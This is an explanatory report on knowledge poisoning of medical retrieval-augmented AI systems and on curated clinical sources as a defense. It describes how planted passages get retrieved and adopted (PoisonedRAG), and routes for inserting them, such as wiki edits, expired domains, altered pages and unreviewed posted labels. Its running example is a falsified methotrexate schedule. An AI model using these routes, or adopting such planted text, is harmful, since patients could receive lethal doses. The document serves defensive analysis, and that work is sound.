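# Curated clinical sources as a defense against poisoned retrieval in medical AI

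## What poisoned retrieval is and why clinical systems restrict their sources

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches passages from a document collection, software adds them to a language model's prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. Many medical question-answering tools for doctors use RAG because a model's training data stops at a certain date, and a clinician who asks about a dose wants to see the text behind the answer.

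Knowledge poisoning means planting false passages in the documents a RAG system searches, so that the system gives an answer the attacker chose. The attacker needs no access to the model. One defense is to restrict the search to texts that a named body has reviewed before publication, such as practice guidelines and official drug labels.

A false passage about a drug can be lethal even if only one word is wrong. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take oral methotrexate once a week, and a patient who takes it every day by mistake can die because the drug damages the bone marrow. A passage that said "daily" instead of "weekly" would look unremarkable to anyone who does not know the drug. Questions about medicines are also common. HLTH (2025), a health-technology events company, reported that they make up nearly 30% of what clinicians ask on UpToDate, a widely used clinical handbook.

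### How a RAG system arrives at an answer

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, often a few paragraphs long, because these fit into a prompt more easily than a whole guideline. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts on similar topics get vectors that are close together. The software then stores the vectors in an index.

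When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too, and a component called the retriever compares that vector with those in the index. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of a text T for a question Q as

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

where f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and for texts, and Sim is a measure of closeness such as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The system keeps the k texts with the highest scores and ignores the rest. It then hands the model the question, the k texts and an instruction to answer from them.

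Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) built a medical system for *When Evidence Contradicts*. They asked six standard questions about each of 1,476 medicines listed by the Australian regulator, and searched PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical articles, for abstracts that might answer them. Each abstract was short enough to serve as one passage, and the encoder converted it into a vector of 384 numbers. An earlier selection step left an average of about 14 abstracts per question. The system passed five of these to the model, which had to answer from those five alone or reply that the evidence was insufficient.

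The similarity score measures how closely texts match in subject and wording, not whether they are true. A sentence that gives the methotrexate schedule for rheumatoid arthritis as once daily will score as similar to one that gives it as once weekly, and both will score as similar to the question. Javadi and colleagues found that even with no attacker involved, contradictions between highly similar abstracts made the models' answers less accurate, and they concluded that similarity alone is an insufficient basis for medical retrieval.

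### The two conditions of a successful poisoning

*PoisonedRAG*, by Zou and colleagues, made the problem widely known. It sets out two conditions that a planted passage must meet. Under the retrieval condition, the passage must rank among the top k for the target question, since only those passages reach the model. Under the generation condition, the passage must lead the model to the attacker's answer once it is in the prompt.

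Both conditions follow from the attacker's objective. The attacker picks M questions Q₁ to Q_M and a false answer R_i for each, then adds a set of passages Γ to the database D. The aim is to maximize the share of questions for which

LLM(Q_i; E(Q_i; D ∪ Γ)) = R_i

E(Q_i; D ∪ Γ) is the set of k texts that the retriever selects from the enlarged database, and the equation holds when the model, given those texts, returns the attacker's answer. The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions for which the equation holds. The two conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeated the question would rank very high but give the model no false answer to adopt. In the methotrexate case, a passage containing the false claim that the drug is taken daily would have to outrank enough true passages to enter the top k. The model would then have to base its answer on that passage rather than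 on any true passages retrieved with it or on what it had learned in training.

Attackers who planted five texts per question succeeded about 90% of the time in databases of millions of texts. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, the attack succeeded 97% of the time against a database of 2,681,468 clean texts, although the attacker could not read the database or query the retriever or the model. Five other attack methods succeeded less than 70% of the time on the same data. Zou and colleagues also tested two defenses, paraphrasing and screening for statistically unusual text, and found both insufficient.

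Dilution offers little protection, even when only five texts in 2.68 million, or about two in a million, are planted. A planted passage competes only with other passages on the same narrow question for the k places in the retrieved results. If k is five, five planted passages can fill them all.

The result should be applied to medical settings with some care. The test questions were mostly general knowledge, and the models, which included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, are old by the standards of late 2026. More important for judging a defense, the experiment began with the false texts already in the database. The 90% figure therefore measures the damage they do once there, not the difficulty of getting them in, which depends on the collection.

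### Curated sources and the claim made for them

Zou and colleagues describe three ways to poison the text a system retrieves. An attacker could edit Wikipedia, publish false pages on websites from which the system collects text, or, as an insider, add text to an organization's private database. They cite a conservative estimate that malicious edits could reach 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Each method requires write access, the ability to add or change text that the system may retrieve. Restricting the sources is an attempt to deny outsiders that access.

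Four kinds of curated source matter here. A practice guideline is a set of recommendations from a specialist society or public agency on the care of a condition. A drug label is the official prescribing information for a medicine, which the manufacturer writes and, for approved drugs, agrees with the regulator. A formulary lists the medicines that a hospital, insurer or health service has chosen, often with dosing and restrictions. A point-of-care reference is a commercial handbook, such as UpToDate or DynaMed, that editors maintain and clinicians consult during care. The amount of review varies a good deal, but a named body takes responsibility for each text before readers see it.

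Open literature is a much larger and less controlled body of text. It includes journal articles, abstracts and preprints (papers posted before peer review) from many publishers. Peer reviewers have read much of it, but anyone may submit a paper, and the operator of a RAG system has not vetted each item. The open web lacks even peer review, and anyone with a website can publish a page about methotrexate.

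The defense rests on the claim that if a system retrieves only from curated sources, an outsider cannot place a false passage where the retriever will find it. The attack would then fail at the retrieval condition, however persuasive the passage is. Much of the defense's appeal is that the model does not have to get better at recognizing falsehoods.

Four risks remain even if the claim holds. An insider with write access can alter a trusted text. Errors or tampering can change a text between the publisher's original and the search index. An outdated guideline or label can mislead readers without any attacker. Finally, curated sources leave some clinical questions unanswered, so an operator may let the system search the open literature again.

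### What the products claim about their sources

Companies already advertise restricted sources to doctors, but they define the restriction differently. Wolters Kluwer, the publisher of UpToDate, makes the strictest claim. Its product page, *UpToDate Expert AI*, describes an assistant that draws "exclusively" on UpToDate's clinical content and links each answer to the topics behind it. At the launch in September 2025, Wolters Kluwer (2025) said, slightly more broadly, that the assistant's reasoning draws solely on the company's own evidence-based content. The broader description now fits the product better because, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Fast, trusted clinical AI answers*, dosing information comes from both UpToDate and Lexidrug, the company's drug reference.

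Open literature still reaches this assistant through UpToDate's editors and authors, who, according to Wolters Kluwer, continuously review journals, trial data, drug labels and abstracts to update the handbook. An editor would therefore have to accept a false paper on methotrexate before it could affect an answer.

OpenEvidence, a free service for US health professionals, draws on a far broader pool of sources. In *Why Was This Source Cited?*, a feature announcement, the company says it chooses among millions of research papers, along with guidelines, regulatory documents and reference materials. It labels sources as highly relevant, from a top journal, or less than a year old. Doctors can't learn from these labels whether anyone beyond the journal has reviewed the text. In its app-store description, OpenEvidence promises answers "grounded in the peer-reviewed medical literature".

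Most of that pool is open literature in the sense used above. Yet *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a preprint that reviews early evaluations of the service, classes it as retrieval-augmented generation on "curated sources". "Curated" can thus describe both a handbook maintained by editors and a large selection of journals. The difference matters considerably for poisoning, because an attacker who targets the journal pool needs to get only one false article published in one participating journal. The preprint also repeats the company's figure that more than 40% of US physicians consult OpenEvidence daily, so the broader model is widely used.

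Medscape, a medical news and reference site, takes a middle position. It describes its assistant as "built only on vetted, trusted medical sources" and lists among them its own expert articles, clinical guidelines, evidence from leading journals and its own news reports. It also keeps adding sources. All of these descriptions come from the vendors, so a hospital relying on them to choose a product would have to ask what the index contains.

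### Reasons for restriction other than security

Wolters Kluwer presents its closed collection mainly as a matter of accuracy. In Fierce Healthcare's news report on the launch, *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market, rolls out gen AI version*, executives contrast the product with general tools such as ChatGPT. According to the report, the company holds that closing the system off from the wider web eliminates the chance of hallucination, meaning invented content. That claim is too strong, because a model can still misread a correct passage or take the schedule for one disease from a passage about another. It could make the second mistake with methotrexate, which doctors also use for cancer on other schedules.

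A more modest version of the argument is sound. A smaller and better-kept collection should hold fewer passages that contradict one another, and contradiction lowered accuracy in the Australian experiment. The abstracts there ran from 1975 to 2025, so the five retrieved passages could reflect advice from different points in half a century of change. Javadi and colleagues also seem to have trusted the regulator's consumer medicine documents more than the open literature, since they took their correct answers from the former and used the latter as the material under test.

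Licensing also affects what a system may search, because publishers own much of the best clinical text and an operator can index in full only what it has the rights to use. OpenEvidence (2025) announced a multi-year agreement with NEJM Group that covers everything the *New England Journal of Medicine* and four sister titles have published since 1990. Cochrane, which is known for its systematic reviews of medical evidence, reports that its publishing partner Wiley will also license those reviews to OpenEvidence. Wolters Kluwer already owns its handbook and has a commercial interest in an assistant that searches only that handbook. Contracts may therefore influence which sources a "trusted" collection includes as much as any judgment about safety does.

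US device law supplies a further reason. Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, which brings it under the oversight of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In section 360j(o) of the U.S. Code's *Title 21*, Congress took some decision-support software out of the device definition, on four conditions:

- The software does not acquire, process or analyze medical images or diagnostic signals.
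- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, for which Congress gave "peer-reviewed clinical studies and clinical practice guidelines" as examples.
- It supports recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables that professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on January 29, 2026. The agency adds textbooks, approved drug and device labeling, and government recommendations to the examples of acceptable medical information. It also accepts information similarly verified as accurate, reliable and supported by evidence. It recommends that developers identify their sources to the user, for instance by giving a guideline's date or version. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways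 from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency repeatedly insists on "well-understood and accepted sources".

The exemption does not cover software that makes recommendations to patients, which remains a device. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions also fails the fourth condition because the professional has too little time to check the recommendation. OpenEvidence admits only verified health professionals, which fits at least the condition about users.

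For poisoning, the most important feature of the law is that it treats a peer-reviewed study and a practice guideline alike. The FDA's examples of exempt software include a tool that matches a patient's details to peer-reviewed publications and one that follows the current version of a drug's label. A developer whose tool searches journals can therefore meet the source condition as easily as one whose tool searches only guidelines and labels. The legal safeguard against a wrong answer is a professional's review of its basis, but the FDA warns of automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestions. Even a doctor who checked the citation behind a poisoned methotrexate answer would find a passage that agreed with it.

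## Who can write to guidelines, labels, formularies and reference works

Restricting a medical system to curated sources protects it only if few people can change those sources and someone competent reads each change before it appears. In the methotrexate example, an operator would want to know who could change "weekly" to "daily", and who else would see the edit before a doctor did. This varies among guidelines, labels, formularies and reference works, and sometimes within one kind of source. For example, a label on the US government's main label website may have had months of expert review or none.

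### Practice guidelines

The sponsor of a guideline, such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), appoints a panel, typically of one or two dozen people, with specialists in the condition, experts in research methods and often patients. The panel decides which questions to answer, specifying for each a group of patients, a treatment, an alternative and the outcomes that matter. Reviewers then carry out a systematic review, in which they search the literature following a written protocol, discard studies that do not fit and extract the results of the rest.

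Many guideline bodies rate this evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Reviewers rate their certainty separately for each outcome, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies have design flaws, disagree with one another, cover patients or treatments unlike those in the question, or give imprecise estimates. They also lower it if unfavorable studies seem to have gone unpublished. They can raise the rating of observational evidence, for instance when the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

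Suppose a panel asks whether folic acid reduces the side effects of methotrexate. Evidence from randomized trials would start at high certainty. If the trials had serious design flaws and their results conflicted, the reviewers might lower the rating two levels, to low. The panel would then consider that certainty along with the likely benefits and harms, patients' preferences and often cost, and make a strong or conditional recommendation. Low certainty usually leads to a conditional one.

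GRADE starts from published findings, so it gives little protection against a fraudulent trial. Panels also don't apply it to every sentence. Practical details such as a dosing schedule often come from the drug label or common practice, and their accuracy depends on authors and reviewers reading carefully. The word "weekly" is probably one of these details.

Conflict-of-interest rules limit who may sit on a guideline panel. The US Institute of Medicine's 2011 standards call for a chair without conflicts, a panel where only a minority of members have them, and funders who play no part in the drafting. They also call for outside reviewers and a public comment period. The standards are voluntary, and specialist societies follow them unevenly. NICE consults registered organizations on its drafts and publishes their comments with its replies. A false recommendation would therefore have to get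 past the panel, the outside reviewers and, in many cases, members of the public who read the draft. Outside reviewers normally play no part in the editorial work of turning the approved text into a web page or journal article.

Publishers differ in how they publicly record changes to guidelines. NICE gives each guideline a reference number. *GUIDE* (2026), a paper on computer-aided consensus in guideline writing, uses these numbers to identify its 14 NICE guidelines, such as NG106 for chronic heart failure. NICE keeps the same number when it revises part of a guideline, so a system also needs the date of the text. Societies often publish guidelines as journal articles and correct them in separate notices, which a search index may store apart from the original or omit.

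No authority controls the word "guideline", so a collection of guidelines may vary widely in quality. *MedGuideX* (2026), a project to train models on guidelines, began with an open collection that other developers had already used for a medical model. Many of the documents were noisy, low-quality or near-duplicates. The team kept only US guidelines from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and from PubMed. A language model then extracted each document's subject, patient group and date, and the team kept the newest of any that matched. This cleaning improves quality but does little to establish who wrote a document, because PubMed indexes guidelines from many publishers and the model extracted the metadata from the text rather than getting it from the issuing body.

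*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sorts its corpus of about 40,000 documents into three tiers, with evidence-based guidelines and regulators' safety documents at the top, consensus statements below them, and textbooks and validated local procedures at the bottom. The team recorded the tier, the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation in separate fields and did not let software infer them. Each medical claim links to a record of the issuing organization, the version and the exact span of text, so the team can find the claims that depend on a guideline when it changes. Publishers do not supply such records in a common format, so an operator who wants them has to build them.

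### How a drug label gains approval

Labels for approved drugs have the strictest formal review of the four. To sell a new prescription medicine in the United States, a company sends the FDA its data and a draft of the prescribing information. According to the FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions about Labeling for Prescription Medicines*, a review team works on the draft from the day the application arrives. The team typically includes doctors who specialize in the disease, clinical pharmacologists, labeling specialists and experts in preventing medication errors. They check that the text is scientifically accurate, meets the regulations and is not promotional or misleading. The company and the agency then edit it over several rounds, and if they cannot agree on the wording, the FDA does not approve the drug.

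The review covers the details that matter most for poisoning. The Dosage and Administration section of every modern label gives the recommended dose and how often to take it, so specialists who do not work for the manufacturer would directly check the methotrexate schedule.

After a drug is approved, the level of review depends on the type of label change. The federal rule *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, published in the eCFR, requires the FDA to approve most new label wording in advance for drugs approved through a new drug application (NDA). For some safety changes, as soon as the FDA receives its request, a company may add or strengthen a warning, add a dosing instruction that makes the drug safer, or delete a false claim. Companies report editorial corrections once a year.

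The faster route lets a company add cautions to a label but not remove them. A company could not lawfully use it to change methotrexate dosing from weekly to daily, because the new instruction would make the drug more dangerous. It would also need prior approval to change the Highlights, the summary at the front of a modern label, except for trivial changes such as the revision date.

Changes to approved labels are also unusually well documented in public. The Highlights give the month and year of the latest revision and list recent major changes by section. FDA training slides show that Drugs@FDA, the agency's database of approved drugs, holds earlier labels as well as the current one. For many drugs, it also has the scientific reviews by agency staff. The Pediatric Trials Network (2026), a US group that studies medicines in children, instructs its researchers to open the label with the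 most recent action date. The FDA keeps a separate log of safety-related label changes since January 2016, but it omits vaccines, nonprescription medicines and generic drugs, which include much of the methotrexate that patients take.

### How labels reach DailyMed and openFDA

A developer who wants to index thousands of labels will usually prefer structured files to PDFs. The structured format is SPL, which the FDA's *Structured Product Labeling* describes as a markup standard that the health-data organization HL7 approved and the agency adopted. Tags mark each section of the label, so software can extract the dosing section directly. CHPA's *Structured Product Labeling*, an explainer from a US trade association for nonprescription medicines, says the requirement to list products in this format began on June 1, 2009. It applies to makers of prescription, nonprescription and veterinary medicines.

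When the FDA approves a label, it posts the text on Drugs@FDA or, for vaccines and some other biological products, on a separate page. The manufacturer has 14 days to submit its own SPL file to the agency's electronic listing system. That file appears on FDALabel, the FDA's search tool, and on DailyMed, a public website run by the National Library of Medicine (NLM). The version that a RAG system is most likely to index therefore comes from the manufacturer.

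According to the National Library of Medicine's *DailyMed Overview*, the library "does not review any SPL content prior to publication", and the FDA may not have verified it either. The posted text may also differ from the latest approved label. The FDA says a company may legitimately have changed a distributor's address or added a warning that the agency is still reviewing. An operator therefore cannot assume that anyone outside the company has compared the posted file with the approved text, although these disclaimers are not evidence that errors are common.

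openFDA, the agency's service for software developers, adds another step. It converts the SPL files into JSON, a format that most programs can read, and updates them weekly. The FDA's *Drug Labeling Overview* states that the agency has neither altered nor verified the content. It also warns users not to rely on openFDA for decisions about medical care.

openFDA and DailyMed do not always hold the same documents. In *PlainPairs*, Kraishan (2026) started with an openFDA export of 264,748 labels and selected the 35,177 prescription labels that included a text for patients. DailyMed had the same version of only 19,778 of these. The other 15,399, or 44%, may include labels of products that are no longer sold, although Kraishan cautions that absence from a list does not prove this. The two-day gap between the export and the DailyMed list could explain some mismatches, but is unlikely to explain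 so many. A developer who downloads the openFDA files may therefore index thousands of labels that a doctor would not find on DailyMed.

Gaps in the metadata make these labels harder to sort. Only 15,022 of the 35,177 had the product data block where openFDA puts generic names and application numbers. Most records also lacked a field for label type, so Kraishan had to infer from a label's sections whether it was in prescription format. These figures cover prescription labels with patient texts, so the proportions may differ in the full export.

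Even a complete record describes one company's product, not a drug in general. *LABEL* (2026), a study of what models know about medicines, searched openFDA for 574 drugs and found labels for 472. It pooled up to five labels per drug because each manufacturer has its own. A search for a generic name could also return a combination product. For example, a search for tretinoin can return a label for tretinoin combined with the antibiotic clindamycin, which includes warnings about colitis because of the clindamycin.

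Duplicate labels can help expose an error, because a US generic must carry largely the same label text as the brand-name drug it copies. The methotrexate labels of different companies should therefore agree on the schedule. A system could flag the one label that said "daily" by comparing them, but would miss the discrepancy if it used only the label that ranked first.

### Posted labels that the FDA has not approved

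DailyMed also carries labels for products that the FDA never approved, which is the larger problem for an allowlist, a list of the only websites a search may use. The library's overview lists dietary supplements, cosmetics, medical foods, and unapproved prescription and nonprescription products among the contents, and all of them appear on the same government website as approved medicines.

Over-the-counter (OTC) drugs are the largest group. The FDA counted 100,766 human OTC labels in FDALabel on June 26, 2026, compared with 59,274 for human prescription drugs and biological products. Some OTC drugs are approved individually, but most reach the market under a monograph, a set of rules for a class of products on matters such as permitted ingredients, doses and warnings. The FDA does not check the posted monograph labels against those rules. If most OTC labels belong to monograph drugs, the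 database contains more than 50,000 labels that no regulator has individually approved.

Homeopathic products and some prescription drugs have had no FDA evaluation. The FDA's *Unapproved Drugs* says the agency tolerates some unapproved prescription drugs, for example when doctors rely on one to treat a serious condition that has no approved drug, or when an approved drug is in short supply. It also says that without FDA review, no one can know whether a drug's label is complete and accurate, and that many health professionals do not realize that some drugs they prescribe are unapproved.

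| Product whose label appears in the official databases | FDA review of the label |
|---|---|
| Approved prescription drug or biological product | Reviewed and approved; the posted file may contain later changes that the FDA has not approved |
| OTC drug with its own approved application | Reviewed and approved, with the same caveat about later changes |
| OTC drug sold under a monograph | No individual approval and no check of the posted label against the monograph |
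| Homeopathic product | None |
| Unapproved prescription drug or medical gas | None |

Medical device labeling needs separate treatment because, according to the FDA, manufacturers submit it to the agency's label repository voluntarily and the agency does not review it before posting.

The FDA assigns a National Drug Code (NDC), the number that identifies a US medicine, to every listed drug, whether or not the drug is approved, so having a code is not evidence of approval. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported on a petition that asked the agency to stop giving the codes to unapproved products. The petitioner argued that the codes made it easier to obtain insurance payments for these drugs. The FDA refused, partly because some products can be sold legally without an individual application.

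Official pages can add to the confusion. The introduction to FDALabel describes it as a tool for searching the labels of "FDA-approved drug products", although the same page lists unapproved homeopathic products among the contents. *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion* (2024) likewise treats the indications in FDALabel as "FDA-approved indications" and describes a filter that checks a model's answer against them. Unless the developers first exclude unapproved products, such a filter could treat a manufacturer's unreviewed claim as an approved use and pass an answer it should have flagged.

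Operators can use the databases' own categories to avoid this mistake. FDALabel lets users search by marketing category, the SPL field that separates approved products from unapproved ones. DailyMed's bulk files come in five subsets, according to Brown University's *DailyMed SPL Dataset*, with human prescription, human OTC and homeopathic labels in separate files. Choosing the prescription subset removes the two largest sources of unapproved text. That subset still includes unapproved prescription drugs, so an operator also has to filter by marketing category.

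Such filtering can greatly shrink a collection. *FDA-approved medications that impair human spermatogenesis* started with the 65,536 labels on DailyMed in April 2015. Excluding OTC, animal and unapproved drugs, along with vaccines, devices and other products, left 22,724. Removing duplicates by hand and keeping only single-ingredient drugs left 1,368. DailyMed has grown since then, but the example suggests how much searching the whole website differs from searching one approved label per drug.

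### Labels in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European equivalent of US prescribing information is the Summary of Product Characteristics, which the company drafts and a regulator approves. For medicines that the EU authorizes centrally, the European Medicines Agency publishes the text with its assessment report. *Overdosage Section in US and EU Labeling* used those reports to find the European labels it compared with American ones. Many older medicines have only national authorizations, and national agencies hold their texts, so an index built from the European Medicines Agency's website alone would miss them.

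For British labels, *Approval status and evidence for WHO essential medicines for children* searched the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency's website and the electronic Medicines Compendium. A private company runs the compendium, and manufacturers supply its texts. As in the United States, a system may download a label from a website that is not run by the organization that approved it.

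### Hospital and insurance formularies

Formulary decisions are more local. In a US hospital, a pharmacy and therapeutics committee of doctors, pharmacists, nurses and administrators decides which medicines to stock and under what restrictions. A pharmacist usually prepares a summary comparing a proposed drug with the alternatives on benefit, safety and cost. The committee discusses the summary and votes, and the hospital's medical leadership often has to confirm the decision.

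The committee looks closely at whether the hospital should use a drug and for whom. It generally relies on the label and commercial drug databases for dosing details and does not repeat the FDA's review. Its members work for, or practice at, the institution whose formulary they write. Insurers' committees have some outside members. Medicare's rules for drug plans require at least one practicing doctor and one practicing pharmacist who are independent of both the plan and drug manufacturers.

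Committee approval does not cover every edit. Pharmacy and information-technology staff turn the committee's decisions into entries in the hospital's ordering software, where they set default doses, frequencies and alerts. For example, a hospital can make "weekly" the default for oral methotrexate to protect patients from a doctor's mistake. Staff who can set that default can usually change it too. Good hospitals require a second person to check such edits, but no outside body reviews them before they take effect. A RAG system that indexes local formulary text therefore depends on its hospital's controls over these edits.

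Access to version histories also varies. Insurers publish their lists of covered drugs and announce many of the changes, while a hospital may keep its formulary and committee minutes on an internal network. Formulary software often logs each edit with a user name, which helps an investigation after an error but does not help outside readers. Formularies clearly mark a drug's local status, such as available, restricted or removed. That status does not establish regulatory approval, since a hospital may have good reasons to stock an unapproved drug during a shortage.

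The *British National Formulary* is a national handbook with its own editorial staff and expert committee. Despite its name, for retrieval it is more like UpToDate than like a hospital formulary.

### Point-of-care references

Publishers of point-of-care references employ editors, often doctors and pharmacists, and commission specialists to write on their own fields. In UpToDate, a typical topic has one or more named authors, a section editor from the same specialty and a deputy editor on the publisher's staff. Outside specialists peer-review it. Several thousand people contribute to UpToDate, but only a handful work on the page about methotrexate. EBSCO's DynaMed also combines staff editors with outside specialists.

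Editors check whether a topic reflects the evidence and whether its advice is consistent with other topics. UpToDate and DynaMed both grade important recommendations, and UpToDate's scheme is based on GRADE. A dosing statement may also have to match the publisher's drug database, which has its own editors. But the publisher commissions, reviews and releases the text, and chooses the peer reviewers. No regulator approves the text, and the public cannot comment on drafts as it can on many guidelines.

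Contributors have to disclose their financial ties, and UpToDate lists these disclosures with each topic, so readers can consider an author's consulting work for a drug company when judging the advice. Disclosure does little against an edit that somebody makes through a colleague's account or without telling the other editors. Protection against such edits depends on which accounts the publisher's editing software allows to release a change and whether it requires a second person's approval. Publishers say much less publicly about these controls than about their authors' credentials.

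Subscription reference works have less detailed public revision histories than drug labels. A topic usually shows the date of its last update, and publishers announce changes they consider important. Subscribers normally see only the current text and have no archive of earlier versions. If someone altered a methotrexate dosing schedule for two days and then restored it, a reader might find no sign of the change. A hospital that licenses the content could detect it by keeping dated copies, if its contract allowed that.

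### The four kinds of source compared

Organizations rarely publish how many people have editing rights, so the write-access figures below are rough estimates of the number involved in a typical text. They include people who can draft a change but need someone else to release it. The entry for labels applies to the United States.

| Source | People with write access | Independent review before publication | Public change log | Machine-readable status |
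|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice guideline | One or two dozen panel members, plus the sponsor's and publisher's staff | Outside reviewers and often public comment, at the better-run bodies | Varies: NICE notes updates, while journals print separate corrections | Seldom in a common format; withdrawal may appear only as a notice |
| Drug label | A small team at one company per label; many companies across DailyMed | FDA approval of the original label and most changes for approved drugs; none for unapproved products | Good for approved drugs on Drugs@FDA; the log of safety changes omits generics and OTC drugs | Marketing category in SPL separates approved from unapproved; openFDA records often lack the product data |
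| Formulary | A committee of perhaps a dozen or more, plus pharmacy and software staff | Usually none from outside the institution | Often public for insurers; often internal for hospitals | Local status, such as restricted or removed, but not necessarily regulatory approval |
| Point-of-care reference | A handful per topic; several thousand contributors to UpToDate in all | Peer reviewers whom the publisher chooses | Update dates and selected announcements; normally no archive of earlier versions | No common field for approved, unapproved or withdrawn advice |

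## Ways to restrict retrieval, and how much of the attack each removes

Once an operator has decided which guidelines, labels and reference works to trust, software has to apply that decision to every query. The operator can copy the chosen texts into a fixed collection and let the system search nothing else. The system can instead search the live web but accept results only from approved sites, or search widely and rank trusted sources higher. The method largely determines how hard it is for an outsider to get a false methotrexate schedule into the model's context.

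### A closed corpus

A closed corpus is a fixed collection of curated sources. The operator obtains the documents, discards those that fail its criteria and indexes the rest. The retriever can search only this collection, so a false page about methotrexate on the open web cannot reach the model through retrieval. Wolters Kluwer describes its UpToDate assistant in roughly these terms.

How well a closed corpus works depends on what the operator includes. One that indexes all of DailyMed, for example, contains labels for products the FDA never approved. Updates are another weak point. Guidelines and labels change, and the easiest way to keep the corpus current is a program that regularly downloads whatever the publisher has posted. If nobody checks the new text, anyone who can write to the publisher's files can in effect write to the corpus.

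Text may also reach the prompt through documents that hospital staff upload, or through parts of a patient's record that the hospital's software adds to the question. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a fake patient's entry in an existing medical database as one example of how an attacker might add text. A closed corpus does not protect against false text in these other inputs, so the operator has to control them separately.

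### A live search with an allowlist

In a live search with an allowlist, a search engine returns results from the web and the software discards any whose address is not on the list. A new guideline becomes available as soon as the search engine finds it, and the operator does not have to store or process thousands of documents. The drawback is that the model reads whatever text is at an approved address, including text added or changed after the operator approved it.

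Many respected sites carry text from outsiders. A specialist society may run a members' forum, and a university may host its students' personal pages. The National Library of Medicine's website hosts both StatPearls, a clinical reference work, and PubMed Central, an archive of full-text articles from thousands of journals. An operator who approves the entire site to reach StatPearls also admits articles from publishers the operator has never considered. Approving only certain sections of a site solves most of this problem, but someone has to update the list when the owner reorganizes the site.

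Domain names can also change hands. A medical society may merge with another or close an old conference website and stop paying for the address. Anyone can register the name after it expires, and an allowlist that still includes it will admit the new owner's pages. Other medical sites may still link to the address, which could help the new pages rank well in web searches. An operator can reduce the risk by regularly checking who owns each approved domain.

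A page may change after the operator has approved it, even if the site keeps the same owner, because an employee might edit it or an intruder might break into the site. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* that an edit to Wikipedia could enter training data if it coincided with a crawl or a data release. Similarly, a closed corpus that copied a page while it was briefly altered would keep the false text until the next update, whereas a live search exposes doctors to the text only while it remains online.

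The operator can detect changes by storing a digital fingerprint of each approved page and rejecting any page that no longer matches until somebody has reviewed it. Signed documents from publishers would also help detect changes. But reviewing every change makes the system behave much like a closed corpus and lose some of the speed that made live search attractive. The software must also check the final address after any redirect, since an approved page can forward to a site not on the list.

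### Ranking by trust as well as similarity

An operator who does not want to give up the open literature can keep it in the search and rank it lower. Each source receives a trust value between 0 and 1, and the system multiplies this into the usual similarity score:

score = similarity × trust^α

The operator chooses the exponent α, which sets how heavily trust counts. If α is 0, the trust term equals 1 for every source and the system ranks on similarity alone. As α rises, sources with low trust lose more of their score. A source with a trust value of 0 scores 0 for any positive α, so the formula acts as a strict allowlist when every trust value is 0 or 1.

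Suppose a doctor asks how often a patient with rheumatoid arthritis should take methotrexate. The drug label passage that gives the weekly schedule has a similarity of 0.60 to the question and a trust value of 1.0. An attacker has published a journal article that gives the schedule as daily and has a similarity of 0.90. The operator has given journals a trust value of 0.7. These figures are illustrative.

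| α | Score of the label passage | Score of the false article | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | False article |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.63 | False article |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.44 | Label passage |

Simply multiplying similarity by trust, with α at 1, leaves the false article on top. The order reverses where the two scores are equal, at 0.90 × 0.7^α = 0.60. Solving for α gives

α = ln(0.90 / 0.60) / ln(1.0 / 0.7) ≈ 1.14

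and the label passage ranks first for any larger value. In general, the threshold is the logarithm of the ratio of the two similarities divided by the logarithm of the inverse ratio of the two trust values.

The threshold also depends on the encoder, because encoders differ in how closely they place genuine passages to questions. Xian and colleagues measured the angle between exam questions and the textbook passages retrieved for them. With MedCPT, an encoder for biomedical text, the average angles were between 41° and 53° (cosine similarities of about 0.60 to 0.75). With Contriever, a general-purpose encoder, they were around 70° (about 0.34). If the methotrexate label scored 0.34 and the false article still scored 0.90, the operator would need an α of about 2.7. An exponent that is adequate for one encoder may therefore fail after a routine change to another.

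A high exponent can rank useful articles too low. At α = 3, a journal article with a trust value of 0.7 keeps only 34% of its similarity score. A legitimate article that directly answered the doctor's question, with a similarity of 0.90, would score 0.31 and rank below a label passage about how to store the tablets, with a similarity of 0.35. As α increases, the system behaves more like a closed corpus and, like one, can miss answers that its most trusted sources don't contain.

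The false article can rank below the label and still reach the prompt. If the system passes five passages to the model and α is 2, at least five passages must score above 0.44 to exclude the article. The trusted sources may not contain that many good matches for a narrow question. The operator can add a separate rule that sets a minimum score or reserves most of the places for trusted text. If the attacker has altered a label, the false passage has the same trust value as the true ones, so the trust term cancels out of the comparison and no choice of α helps.

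### The three steps of a successful attack

Restriction and ranking act at different points in the attack. An attacker has to get a false passage into the searchable text, the retriever has to select it, and the model has to use it in its answer, which is called adoption. The probability of success is therefore

P(success) = P(write) × P(retrieved, given written) × P(adopted, given retrieved)

P(write) needs a time limit, so it can be defined as the chance that the attacker inserts the passage within a year. The other two factors correspond to the retrieval and generation conditions in *PoisonedRAG*. Its success rates of around 90% are estimates of these two factors combined, with P(write) set to 1.

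The next table applies the formula to the methotrexate attack, again with illustrative numbers, to show which factor each design changes.

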